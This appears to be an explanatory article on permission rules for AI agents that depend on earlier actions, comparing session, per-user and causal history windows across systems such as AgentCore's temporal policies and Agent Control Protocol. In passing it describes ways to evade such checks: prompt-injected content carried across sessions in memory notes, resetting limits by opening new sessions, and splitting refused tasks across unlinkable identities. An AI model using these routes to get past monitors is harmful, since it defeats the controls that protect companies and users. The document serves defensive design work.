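# Whose past actions should an AI agent's permission rules count?

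## What a history-dependent rule counts

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal that a person has set in ordinary language. Companies use agents to answer customers, prepare reports and pay invoices, and limit what the agents can do with permission rules. Many of these rules, such as "this agent may not delete customer records," depend only on the action requested. Under a history-dependent rule, whether an action is allowed also depends on earlier actions. Examples are "no external email after reading payroll data" and "at most $10,000 transferred in a day."

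To apply a history-dependent rule, we must first decide which earlier actions count. An agent may hold many conversations at once, pass work to other agents and leave notes for itself. "What has already happened" could mean the last ten minutes of one conversation, or everything a company's agents have done since Monday. The same rule can allow an action under one reading and forbid it under the other.

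### The parts of an agent system

A language model on its own produces text. It acts on the world through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named tool (a database query, a web search, an email, a payment) with particular arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call this sequence of steps an execution path. They have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands, and the same agent may take a different path each time it attempts the same task.

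A session is a series of agent actions under one identifier, often one conversation. Each running copy of an agent is an instance, and a deployment may run many instances at once. An agent can also start another agent, a subagent, to do part of its task. Kaptein and colleagues treat this as a single step that contains a whole sub-path. Persistent memory is the notes, files or database entries that an agent writes in one session and can read in a later one. The principal is the authenticated user, account or service on whose authority the agent acts. Checking a password is not enough to know the principal. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which specific actions its holder may take.

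The enforcement point is the component that applies the rules, and it sits outside the model and allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places it between the agent and every tool, as a gateway or proxy that every proposed action must pass through. Along with the action, the enforcement point receives facts that ordinary access control lacks, including whether the instruction came from the principal or from content the agent retrieved, how much the action is worth, whether it is reversible, and the session's accumulated steps and spending. The last item is a history, and it covers only what happened in that session.

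### Rules with and without a past

Ordinary access control works from a list of who may do what. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read a database and permission to send email can leak the database. An administrator can prevent the leak by removing one of the permissions, but this also stops all the legitimate work that needs it. The list cannot forbid a sequence of actions, such as emailing an outsider straight after reading the database, which may be theft even though each action is harmless on its own.

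Fernandez (2026) measured the difference in *Agent Control Protocol*, a draft standard for controlling agent actions. He sent 500 financial transfer requests, each valid on its own, through two engines with identical risk scoring. The engine without memory approved all 500. The engine that also counted earlier requests let 2 through without review, began to escalate after 3 and refused after 11. Fernandez was testing his own protocol, and the gap follows from the set-up, since an engine that judges each request alone must return the same verdict on 500 requests with the same score. The test illustrates the logic well but gives little evidence of how often real agents behave this way.

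### Security automata and programs with a record

Computer security used history-dependent rules long before language models existed. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that monitor a running system, which he called the target, and stop it when its next step would break a policy. He showed that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation can be identified after a finite number of steps and can't be undone by later ones. Basin and colleagues (2012), who refined his work, note that rules about past access requests are safety properties.

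Schneider wrote policies as security automata. His first example, which forbids sending a message after reading a file, needs two states. The automaton starts in the state "no file read". Reading a file moves it to "file read", which has no transition for a send. If the target program then attempts a send, the automaton rejects the step and the mechanism terminates the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) added automata that can suppress one action and let the program continue, which is closer to what an enforcement point does when it blocks a single tool call.

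The automaton keeps one bit of state instead of a log of the past, and that bit is enough for this policy. The past it covers begins when the target is created, because that also creates a new automaton in its initial state. But Schneider allowed the target to be an object, a module, a process, a subsystem or an entire system, and his theory works equally well for each, so the policy's author has to choose whose past counts before applying it.

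*History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) describes Deeds, a Java system for controlling small programs that web browsers downloaded and ran. Deeds kept a selective record of each program's access requests. Under one policy, a program that had opened a local file could not open a network connection, and vice versa, so it could not leak anything from the disk. Other policies limited how often a program could contact its home site, or required three out of five known people to make the same request within a set period. Keeping these records added little overhead because a pair of true-or-false values usually summarized them. With ten rule handlers attached, opening and closing files took less than 5 percent longer.

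Deeds identified a program by a cryptographic hash of all its downloaded code. A rival design identified programs by the server they came from, and its designers had suggested using the supplier's identity instead. In 1998, Edjlali and colleagues objected that identifying programs by supplier gave every program from one supplier "a single merged history", which made little sense for rules about individual programs. Deeds also saved histories to disk, because otherwise an attacker could run several programs in turn that each followed the rules but together broke them.

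Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control Based on Execution History*, tracked which code had run, whereas Schneider and Deeds had tracked sensitive requests. The standard method of the time, stack inspection, checked only code whose calls had not yet finished. Suppose a trusted program calls an untrusted plug-in, the plug-in returns a file name, and the program deletes that file. The plug-in has finished by the time of the check, so stack inspection does not check it. Abadi and Fournet kept a variable of current rights and, each time a piece of code ran, reduced those rights to the ones that code also held. The plug-in has no right to delete files, so after the call the program has none either, unless it explicitly restores the right. Each thread, a strand of execution within a program, typically had its own variable. A new thread began with its parent's rights, and when two threads joined,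 only the rights they had in common remained.

In most of this work, the history covered one run of a program, and Deeds extended it to all runs of the same code. Agents have no equally convenient unit. One server process may answer many users' requests, so its history would mix actions taken for different people, and a hash of the code would not distinguish between instances of a deployment. A session has a clear start, but a user or developer can open a new one at any time, while the notes, files and completed payments from the old one remain. Text in a note can also influence the next session much as code would. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several sessions, describes a field that mostly uses the session anyway, with agent security that "still resets to zero every session".

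### The history window

A permission rule gives a proposed action *a* the verdict *P*(*a*, *W*(*a*)). *W*(*a*) is the history window, the set of past events that the rule counts for *a*, and *P* is a function that returns "allow" or "block". A rule about the present request alone is the special case in which the verdict doesn't depend on *W*(*a*). Two companies can adopt the same *P* and still reach opposite verdicts on the same action because they chose different windows.

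Kaptein and colleagues use a similar function with four inputs: the agent, its path so far, the proposed action, and a shared state that records facts about other agents. The path and the shared state together serve as *W*(*a*). The function returns a probability of violation, though they expect most rules in practice to be yes-or-no thresholds. They also expect most policies to ignore the shared state, which holds only where one agent's path on one task is the right window. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it does not test this expectation.

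Three choices describe a window. One is the key that groups events, which can be the session, the user, the agent or the whole deployment. *Safer in the Clouds* (Bodei, Dinh and Ferrari, 2010) gave an entire cloud server a single history, so a decision about one user's request could depend on changes caused by other users' requests. A key can be too broad for its purpose. Fernandez first counted request rates per agent and found that rapid, harmless work in one context raised the agent's risk score in unrelated high-value contexts, where the engine then refused legitimate requests, so he narrowed the key to the combination of agent, capability and resource.

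Another choice is how far back the rule counts: to the start of the session, over the last 24 hours, or without limit. Under the Deeds rule about three approvals out of five, older requests dropped out of the count.

The remaining choice is which links between events the window follows. *TOMOYO Linux*, a paper by Harada, Hashimoto and colleagues first published in Japanese in 2012, describes an access control system for Linux that follows the links created when one process starts another. The system attaches to each process the chain of programs that led to it from system start-up. An administrator can then give a command shell wide rights if the user logged in at the machine's own console and narrow rights if the user logged in remotely. The chain records only launches, so it doesn't show when one process reads a file that another wrote.

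For agents, the relevant links also include messages and memory. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a system for enforcing rules across fleets of different agents, finds some of these links by matching content. If an outgoing message contains a sensitive value that the enforcement point observed earlier, the enforcement point can trace the value to its source. This method might miss a loose summary of the same data, because the summary might not contain the exact value.

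### One example under three windows

Ana's agent works in three sessions. On Monday at 15:00, in session 1, it reads an untrusted web page, saves a note to persistent memory, transfers $4,000 and receives approval for one email to a supplier, in that order. On Tuesday, session 2 reads the note, which is the only thing passed to it from session 1, and starts a subagent, which reads payroll data and returns a summary. The agent then tries to send an external email. On Tuesday at 10:00, a parallel session 3, which has read nothing from the others, tries to transfer $7,000.

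Three rules apply:

- R1: no external email once untrusted content and payroll data are both in the history.
- R2: at most $10,000 transferred in 24 hours.
- R3: an external email needs a prior approval.

R1 closely resembles Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, which allows an agent at most two of three properties "within a session": processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing state or communicating externally. Meta adds that an agent that needs all three without starting a new session must not operate autonomously. Meta's rule specifies the session as its window, but R1, R2 and R3 don't specify one, so each can use any of three. The session window contains the events with the same session identifier as the action. The user window contains everything the agent did on Ana's authority. The causal window contains the events, in any session, that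 could have influenced the action through messages, tool results or stored data.

| Rule and attempted action | Session window | User window | Causal window |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: external email in session 2 | Allowed: the web page belongs to session 1 | Blocked: web page and payroll data both count | Blocked: the note leads back to the web page, the summary to the payroll data |
| R2: $7,000 transfer in session 3 | Allowed: total $7,000 | Blocked: total $11,000 | Allowed: total $7,000 |
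| R3: external email in session 2 | Blocked: session 2 has no approval | Allowed: Monday's approval counts | Blocked: the approval came after the note |

The session verdict on R1 is the same whether or not the subagent's payroll read counts as part of session 2, because the web page is outside that session. The verdict does depend on the note carrying no mark of where its content came from. For R2, the two transfers are only 19 hours apart, so the 24-hour window includes Monday's $4,000. The causal window excludes it because nothing from session 1 reached session 3, even though $11,000 would still have left the account.

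The causal verdict on R3 depends on the order of events in session 1. The agent saved the note before it received the approval, so the approval could not have shaped the note, and no other route leads from the approval to Tuesday's email. If the agent had saved the note after the approval, the approval would be in the email's causal past and R3 would allow the email.

A company that enforced all three rules together would block the email under every window. R3 blocks it under the session window, R1 under the user window, and both under the causal window. Someone who tested only the combined rules would see the email blocked each time and could miss that the windows differ.

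The user window contains every event in the session window, plus others. Those extra events change R1 and R2 from "allowed" to "blocked" and R3 from "blocked" to "allowed", so a wider window makes R1 and R2 stricter but can make R3 laxer. How much laxer depends on what the record keeps of an approval. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), a study of stored approvals in long-lived agents, compares policies that retain different amounts of information about an approved action. At the tool level, the record retains only the operation, so approval for one email would match any later email. R3 as worded is just as coarse. Under the user window, Monday's approval of a message to a supplier allows Tuesday's email to any outsider. If R3 also required the recipient to match, the user window would allow that email only if it went to the same supplier.

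## The case for counting one session

People usually open a conversation with an agent to get one thing done, and many history-dependent rules concern the steps of a single task. *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, part of the documentation for Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud-computing business), gives the example of an agent that may deploy software only after running the tests in the same session. If the rule counted everything the agent had done for the user, yesterday's tests of a different program would satisfy it. Counting only the current session excludes those tests without having to name the program in the rule.

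A session window also keeps unrelated work apart. In another of AWS's examples, a healthcare agent can read patient charts and send messages to outside systems, but once it has read a chart, it can't send anything outside for the rest of the session. Under a user window, if a nurse opened one chart, the agent couldn't send outside messages in any of her other sessions. The rule is overcautious even within one session, because it blocks outside messages that contain nothing from the chart, but the restriction ends with the session. Lifting it then is safe if the next session starts with an empty context, because the model has no chart to leak. With persistent memory, the next session may not start empty, as happened with Ana's note.

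Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues point out in *Contextual Policies in Omnigent* that users tire of approval prompts, and that a session window can also spare them some. A coding agent needs to ask before publishing code only in sessions where it has downloaded a web page that might contain an attack.

Short histories are also faster to check and less sensitive to store. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that the time needed to evaluate a rule can depend on the length of the event log, and that the log may hold sensitive data. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) recommends keeping sessions narrow because AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, handles at most one authorization request per session at a time.

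### Temporal policies in AgentCore

AgentCore enforces rules at a gateway that routes an agent's calls to tools, models and other agents. Administrators write rules about single requests in a language called Cedar. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar that adds what AWS calls temporal policies, rules that can also refer to earlier events. The gateway denies any action that no "permit" rule covers, and a "forbid" rule overrides a "permit" rule.

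The gateway records up to three kinds of event for each action, which AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines. A *request* event records an authorized call, a *response* event records that the tool succeeded, and an *error* event records that the gateway denied the call or that the tool failed. Each event carries a session ID, and a condition can match only events with the same session ID as the current request. Dogwood's main operators in AgentCore work as follows, for a request at time *t* and a time window of length *d*:

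- `formerly within` is true if a matching event occurred between *t* − *d* and *t*. A rule can allow a sale of shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour.
- `since within` is true if an anchor event occurred in that interval and a second condition has held ever since. A rule can allow a transfer only if an approval came within the past hour and no transfer has completed since, so that each approval covers one transfer.
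- `count` gives the number of matching events in the interval, including the current request. A rule that forbids transfers when the count for the last five minutes exceeds three allows three transfers and blocks the fourth.
- `sum` adds up a field of the matching events, again including the current request. If a rule forbids transfers once the total reaches 3,000, two transfers of 1,000 go through and the third does not.

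Rule R1 from the previous section, which forbids external email once untrusted content and payroll data are both in the history, needs two uses of `formerly within`. With invented tool names, it would look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Mail___send_external", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Web___fetch"::request{ eventResource: resource }
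    && formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Payroll___read"::request{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

R1 matches requests because the gateway doesn't record a response until shortly after the call completes. If R1 matched responses, an agent could receive the payroll data and send the email before the gateway had recorded the response.

The same choice matters for spending caps. InfoQ repeats an example from AWS in which an agent submits three transfers of $2,000 before any of them settles. A $5,000 cap that sums responses allows all three because there are no responses yet, whereas a cap that sums requests blocks the third. Handling one authorization at a time doesn't help, since the gateway can authorize all three in turn before the first one completes. Similarly, two transfers in quick succession could both rely on the one-use approval above, since only a completed transfer uses it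 up.

Rule writers can also count the wrong action. AWS's walkthrough for a private bank includes a rule meant to cap trades at $60,000 per session. As printed, the rule sums a cost field on requests for market prices, so the total doesn't include the trades.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a policy engine (the component that holds and evaluates a set of rules) can have up to 25 temporal policies, each with up to three temporal operators. No condition can cover more than 24 hours. A session expires after 24 hours without activity, and nobody can close it sooner. These rules and quotas were the same in September 2026 as at the August launch, although AWS listed more Regions.

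A conversation in steady use can outlast the 24-hour window. In the healthcare example, the chart would then drop out of the history while its contents remained in the model's context, and the agent could send messages outside again. (A later section deals with the choice of window length.)

AWS has since brought Dogwood to developers' own machines. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox, released in October, that confines a coding agent and sends its actions through four checkpoints, one each for shell commands, Python code, tool servers and network traffic. All four write to one history, so a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent reads a customer file, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. But the history doesn't record reads of files that the developer lets the agent access directly.

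### Who decides where a session begins

The caller chooses the session ID and sends it in a header with each request to AgentCore's gateway. The ID can be any string of 1 to 128 letters, digits and hyphens, though AWS recommends a random one. The first request with a new ID creates the session, so no registration is needed. The person who writes a Dogwood rule sets the condition and its time span, but the application's developer sets the session ID that groups events, and can therefore change the verdict on an action without editing the rule.

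According to AWS's August walkthrough, AgentCore generates an ID if the caller leaves it out, but according to AWS's documentation, the gateway rejects the request if a temporal policy is in force. Rejecting the request is safer for spending caps, because a newly generated ID would give each such request an empty history and the total would never build up.

A gateway that authenticates its callers identifies a session by combining the session ID with the caller's identity. Two users who send the same ID therefore have separate histories, and one person's session contains no calls made by anyone else. A rule like the one in Deeds that required approval from three out of five people would need some tool to collect the approvals and report them within the requester's session. AWS warns that `count` counts events whether or not they came from different people.

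A gateway without authentication has no identity to combine with the ID, so all callers who send the same ID share one history. One caller's transfers use up another's allowance. If a rule requires callers to run tests before deploying, one caller's test run could also satisfy it for another. AWS calls temporal policies on such gateways "advisory only".

A user's request first reaches the AgentCore gateway, which issues a signed token containing the session ID and the caller's identity and passes it to the agent. When the agent calls a tool, AgentCore exchanges the token for a new one with the same two values, and the gateway uses them to find the right history. Each token lasts 15 minutes, and the agent can't read or alter it. An agent that can reach its tools only by this route can't move itself into a fresh session, even if a web page tricks it into trying, but the application that sends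 the first request can still start one. Any other software that the request passes through must forward the token, and the AgentCore components must all be in one AWS account and Region.

### Amazon's comparison of session scopes

AWS's documentation compares four ways to assign session IDs:

| One ID per | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation (recommended) | Natural boundary that users understand; limits reset between conversations | The agent needs a new session to get fresh limits |
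| User | Rules cover all of a user's conversations, which suits daily budgets | Limits do not reset within 24 hours; unrelated tasks share them |
| Task | Fits a workflow of several steps, such as processing one order | The application must keep track of which ID belongs to which task |
| Request | Every request is independent | No history, which in effect disables temporal policies |

AWS advises developers to start with one ID per conversation because it suits most interactive agents. It recommends one ID per user when a limit, such as ten transfers a day, must hold across conversations. It advises against using one ID for all users, which would make per-user limits meaningless.

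The last row of the table is true of caps and prohibitions, which can't block anything without earlier events. A rule that requires an earlier event does the opposite. With one ID per request, R3 would block every external email, because the approval and the email could never be in the same session.

### Denied actions and changed policies

AgentCore records a denied action as an error, so the action can't satisfy a rule that requires a completed response. If an administrator allows transfers only to accounts that the agent has looked up, but forgets to permit the lookup, the gateway denies the lookup by default. It then denies the transfer because there is no response to match. The cause may be hard to spot because the agent attempted the steps in the right order. Adding a separate rule that permits the lookup fixes the problem.

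Errors can also count against the agent. One of AWS's sample rules blocks transfers for three minutes after the gateway denies a balance lookup, on the theory that a denied action is a warning sign. Since a tool failure produces the same kind of event, a database outage would also block transfers.

When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore invalidates the engine's open sessions. The next request in each session fails, and the caller must start a new one with an empty history. AWS's reason is that the recorded history no longer matches the rules. That is a fair reason when a new rule depends on details the old events lack, but changing a spending cap doesn't change the amounts already recorded. If a user has sent $4,000 under a $10,000 cap and the company lowers the cap to $8,000, the new session allows almost $8,000 more. The total could approach $12,000, which is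 above both caps.

The reset affects R1 too. The gateway discards its history, but the application may continue the same conversation under a new session ID. The model would then still have the payroll data in its context, but the gateway would have no record that the model had read it. An application can avoid this by ending the conversation whenever the gateway invalidates the session.

Policy changes may become more frequent. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service, in preview since December, that drafts policies with a language model. The service shows which recorded calls the drafts would have blocked, deploys approved policies to AgentCore or Strands Box, and can propose updates based on an agent's recent activity. Each approved update that changes a temporal policy in AgentCore would reset the histories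 again.

### Limits that end with the session

The main weakness of the session window, which AWS acknowledges in its documentation, is that a temporal rate limit "constrains activity within a session rather than across all of a ...". A caller who has used up a limit of three transfers can open a new session and make three more. AWS therefore describes the per-session rate limit as "not a security control against a determined caller" and recommends it for shaping the behavior of callers who cooperate. (A later section covers measured attacks that use several sessions.) The same reset, which AWS lists as an advantage of per-conversation IDs, helps the nurse who has finished with a chart but also helps someone who wants to exceed a spending limit.

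The obvious reply is to give each user a stable ID, which works only if the company's own server assigns it. With one ID for all of Ana's conversations, R2 would add Monday's $4,000 transfer to Tuesday's $7,000 and block the second. If the user's software or the agent can choose the ID, either can restart the count from zero by choosing a new one.

A per-user ID also gives up the benefits of narrow sessions. All of Ana's conversations would have to share AgentCore's single authorization slot. R1 would count Monday's web page against any email she sent before 15:00 on Tuesday, even from a conversation that had received nothing from that page. R3 would need the stricter wording that also matches the recipient, which Dogwood allows.

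AgentCore does have separate per-user rate limits. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes limits on requests, model tokens and connection time across everything behind the gateway. These limits apply per second or per minute, so they can stop a runaway loop but can't hold a user to $10,000 a day.

Each request to AgentCore carries only one session ID, which makes it hard for a company to apply R1 to a conversation and R2 to a user. An application that calls the gateway directly could send transfers under a per-user ID and everything else under a conversation ID. R2 would then work across conversations, but no rule could link a transfer to what the agent had read beforehand, because the reads and the transfer would be in different sessions.

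Databricks, a data and AI company, combines the two windows in Omnigent, open-source software that was in alpha when it was announced. Omnigent launches other agent programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, and checks their tool calls. Zaharia and colleagues explain that each policy is a function that takes its saved state and a new event, and returns a decision and any changes to that state. The policy can allow the action, deny it, alter it or ask the user. Omnigent keeps a separate state for each policy in each session, and no other policy can read it. This is close to Schneider's automata, which also kept only what the policy needed. AgentCore instead keeps the events and evaluates its rules against them.

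The saved state can be very small. Omnigent's risk policy keeps one number, which rises as the agent handles sensitive material. Once the number passes a threshold, the agent needs the user's approval to send an email, so the user can lift an overcautious restriction without opening a new session. The Google Drive policy lets an agent edit only documents it created in the session. If the agent opens a confidential document, it can then write only to documents on the confidential list, which rules out any other files it created earlier.

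A policy added to Omnigent halfway through a session would start without any state from the first half. AgentCore could in principle use its event log to give a new rule that earlier history, but it ends the session instead.

When spending on model calls reaches a soft limit, Omnigent's budget policy asks the user whether to continue. At a hard limit, it blocks the expensive model. Zaharia and colleagues recommend a per-session budget for a single task, but add that a company can also set a daily cap for each user so that nobody can run up costs by opening many conversations.

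## The case for counting everything done for one user or by one deployment

A rule meant to limit a total should count everything that contributes to it. A daily spending cap for each user makes sense because spending adds up across conversations. Ana's two transfers would cost her employer $11,000 whether or not they happen in the same session. Similarly, someone who reads 50 customer records in each of 20 conversations has read 1,000 records.

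Responsibility also belongs to people and companies, and a session ID identifies neither. *SARC* (2026), a proposed architecture for governing agents, treats attribution as the most consequential governance question in multi-agent systems. It requires every log entry to name the principal, the agent that planned the action, the agent that executed it, the tool, the authority for the action and the rules applied to it.

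A record that follows the user can also expose misuse that no single session shows. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, recount a case in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and divided the work into tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. (A later section covers detectors that do this.)

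### Choosing the key

"One user or one deployment" could mean at least six different keys:

| Key | Catches | Misses | Wrongly groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human user | Totals over all of a person's conversations and accounts | Several people working toward one total | One person's unrelated tasks |
| Account | Totals over all conversations under one login | The same person's second account | People who share a login |
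| Credential | Everything done with one key or token | Whatever the same user does with another key | Everyone whose requests use that key |
| Agent identity | Bursts and repeated denials by one agent, whoever gives the orders | One user who works through several agents | All users of a shared agent |
| Customer organization | Totals over a company's staff or end users | One person who uses two companies' products | One offender and all the company's other users |
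| Whole deployment | Totals over every user and instance | What the same people do elsewhere | Everybody |

An agent's history would restart at every renewal if it were stored under the agent's credential, which looks like the easiest key because most requests already carry one. Good security practice makes these renewals frequent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends giving each agent credentials that last only minutes and renew automatically. Each new credential carries the same agent name, so a history stored under the name would survive.

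Whether a rule counts actions by organization or by individual user matters a great deal when the penalty is losing access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if suspicious activity from a company that builds products on its models passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organization. If the company sends a distinct "safety identifier" for each end user, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar arrangement for requests that Vercel, a cloud-hosting company, relays to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

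These identifiers depend on the company's own records. OpenAI's *safety best practices* recommends a hash of the username or email address, which stays the same across logins. For visitors who don't log in, it suggests a session ID, so the user window covers only one session. OpenAI's *Safety checks* adds that blocking a user works only if the company stops that user from opening a new account.

### Shared service accounts

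A service account is a login that belongs to software instead of a person. Suppose 20 clerks use one invoice agent, which pays suppliers through a single service account. If R2 counts per account, all 20 share one $10,000 allowance, and a few large invoices on Monday morning stop everyone's payments. The company could raise the cap to $200,000, or $10,000 per clerk, but one clerk could then send the whole $200,000. Under R3, one clerk's approval would allow another clerk's email. After a fraudulent payment, the log would show the service account's name but not the clerk's.

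*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists causes of failed attribution, including shared credentials, agents that serve several people without recording whom each task was for, and identity systems that don't connect agents to accountable people. It recommends giving each agent a persistent ID and a named owner, as does Infosecurity Magazine. But the owner oversees the agent, so the owner's name doesn't show which clerk asked for a payment.

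To count payments per clerk, the enforcement point needs the clerk's name on each request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a delegation token that names the person, the task, the permitted tools, the budget and an expiry time. OAuth 2.0 token exchange, an existing internet standard, supports such tokens. The enforcement point could then count a payment against both Ana and the invoice agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VERA in which a shared agent keeps its access after the company withdraws one clerk's authority, as long as someone else's authorization independently supports that access.

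The person's name can still get lost when agents delegate to other agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), once delegation becomes recursive, the chain of authorization is no longer tied to a person, and harm done three delegations down may be impossible to trace to anyone responsible.

Someone harmed by an agent has even less information, because they usually can't see which account runs it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron and Gressel, 2026) proposes that an authorized party place distinctive signals in content the agent will read, and that the model vendor then search its logs from a narrow period for those signals. In the paper's tests, this method reliably found the right session. But the session leads to an account, and if that is a shared service account, the person who gave the order is still unknown.

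### How Agent Control Protocol uses its record

Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol, the draft standard that stopped most of 500 repeated transfers, stores its history mainly under the agent's ID. Its decision function stores nothing. The function takes a request, fetches a few counts through an interface called LedgerQuerier, and computes a risk score. A separate store behind the interface holds the counts, and a company can replace that store without changing the rules. An auditor who has the request and the counts can also reproduce any past decision. The calculation takes less than a microsecond, so the speed of the whole system depends mainly on the store. (A later section covers the engineering of shared counters.)

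The score, capped at 100, adds points for the type of action, the sensitivity of the resource, the context and the agent's history. A payment starts at 35. At the standard settings, the engine approves requests that score up to 39, refers those from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies the rest. Three rules in the current version add points for suspicious patterns:

- 20 points if the agent has made more than 10 requests for the same action on the same resource within a minute
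- 15 points if the engine has denied the agent at least three times within 24 hours
- 15 points if the agent has made at least three requests for the same action on the same resource within five minutes

Three denials within ten minutes also start a cooldown, during which the engine refuses everything the agent requests.

These rules explain the 500-transfer result. Each transfer scored 35 on its own. The third scored 50 and was sent to a person for review. The eleventh scored 70. The thirteenth was the third to be denied, so the cooldown applied to the remaining 487. Fernandez gave all the requests the same timestamp, so no event became too old to count. He also recorded each request before scoring it, whereas his specification records it afterwards. In the specified order, three transfers would have gone through without review instead of two.

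In another test, a system audit normally scored 60, which sent it to human review. Fernandez then simulated an attack that brought the agent's denials to three within ten minutes, and the cooldown blocked everything the agent tried. After the cooldown ended, the denials still added 15 points to every request. A weather lookup went through at 15, but the audit now scored 75 and the engine refused it. Fernandez calls this intentional tightening. It makes sense if the agent is still under an attacker's influence, but if the attack came from a web page that is no longer in the agent's context, the company loses its audit for no benefit.

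The engine can also count legitimate requests against an agent. In a five-turn demonstration with a real language model, it refused two transfers that a planted instruction had caused, then refused a genuine $50 transfer to a savings account. All three got the same score because the engine scores the type of action and resource, not the amount or recipient. The genuine transfer was the third denial, so it started the cooldown.

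The system tracks denials and cooldowns by agent ID alone, unlike request rates, and counts nothing by user or session. If the 20 clerks share one agent, three denials for one clerk stop work for all of them. A clerk with five agents gets five separate counts. Fernandez tested this with lower thresholds, and five agents each got exactly two transfers approved before review, ten in all. He suggests adding up denials by resource across all agents, which would catch such a group but could cause false alarms in busy, legitimate systems.

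Fernandez used mostly scripted requests in these tests, so they don't show how often the rules would stop honest work in a real company.

### The cost of a broad history

A broad history causes the most trouble for rules about information. Suppose that on Tuesday, after session 2 has read the payroll data, Ana asks the agent in session 3 to email a receipt to a supplier. R1 blocks the email under the user window, although session 3 has received nothing from the web page or the payroll data and can't leak either. If R1 counted the whole deployment, one employee's web page and another's payroll query would block external email for everyone. In a large company both happen every day, so R1 would amount to a ban on external email.

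One reply is to give each rule its own window, so that R2 counts everything done for Ana and R1 leaves out unrelated sessions. Fernandez's protocol already uses different keys for different rules in this way, but this means the enforcement point needs several keys for every request.

Another reply is that the system can ask a person instead of blocking the action. Ana can open the receipt and see that it contains no salaries. This works for R1 because the rule mainly protects Ana and her employer from an agent that someone has tricked. But R2 may exist to protect the employer from Ana, and then someone else must approve the transfer. Either way, the broader the history, the more harmless requests people have to check.

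### Identities that nobody can link

Every key so far fails if one person can act under several identities that nobody can connect, because their history then splits into several that each look harmless. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask how well any monitor could handle this. They study tasks that a language model service would refuse outright, but that someone can split into requests ordinary users also make for good reasons.

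In the model, a linkable group is the set of requests that a service can connect through accounts, timing or other data. An access coalition is a party that can combine the answers it receives. The monitor has a complete record of the requests so far and of the linkable group each belongs to. It has unlimited computing power and may also have exact information about what each answer would make possible. But it has no information about who combines the answers after they leave the service.

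Suppose three linkable groups each receive one part of a harmful task. The groups may belong to one person or to three strangers. The service has the same data in both cases, so it must treat them the same way. A better language model couldn't tell them apart from that data either.

The monitor can still stop attacks by refusing ordinary requests along with harmful ones. If the attacker gets one attempt, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from ordinary requests for the same parts, the lowest achievable attack success rate is

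*S* = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

*B* is the average number of ordinary requests that the monitor refuses. *D* is the number it would have to refuse to stop every task. Blocking one part is enough to stop a task, so the monitor refuses the part that the fewest ordinary users want, and *D* is the number of ordinary requests for that part, summed over all tasks. Sun and colleagues assembled 91 programming tasks with 365 parts, and 11,393 ordinary requests for the same parts. *D* was 1,998, so even an ideal monitor would have to refuse 17.5 percent of the ordinary requests to stop every attack.

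The share of ordinary requests refused falls to about 0.8 percent if ordinary users keep returning under recognizable identities and the attacker doesn't, because the monitor can then single out unfamiliar users. Stable user histories therefore help to clear honest users as well as catch dishonest ones. This advantage fades when attackers can try again. If the monitor refused 1 percent of ordinary requests, an attacker would have a 37 percent chance of success after two attempts and 92 percent after sixteen.

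Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including one with no defense. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1 percent of ordinary requests for the same parts and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. On types of task new to the defenses, when ordinary requests for the same parts were plentiful, every policy within those limits let at least 99 percent of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. When such requests were as rare as the attacker's own, one policy held first-attempt success to about 40 percent, but the success rate rose to 84 percent by the fifth attempt.

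One of the ten policies had exact information about which part each request would supply. It stopped every attack when it used a single history for the whole service, but it refused 22 percent of the ordinary requests for the same parts. Using a separate history for each linkable group, it refused none of those ordinary requests but stopped no attacks that used new identities.

The tasks were synthetic, and language models wrote the ordinary requests for the same parts, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a real service. They also depend on which requests one counts. In one of the test mixes, only 0.061 percent of ordinary requests were for any of the parts, so using the single shared history would have meant refusing only about 0.016 percent of all ordinary requests. Sun and colleagues warn that such a figure can understate the burden of a defense, since the refusals fall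 on the few people whose legitimate work needs those parts.

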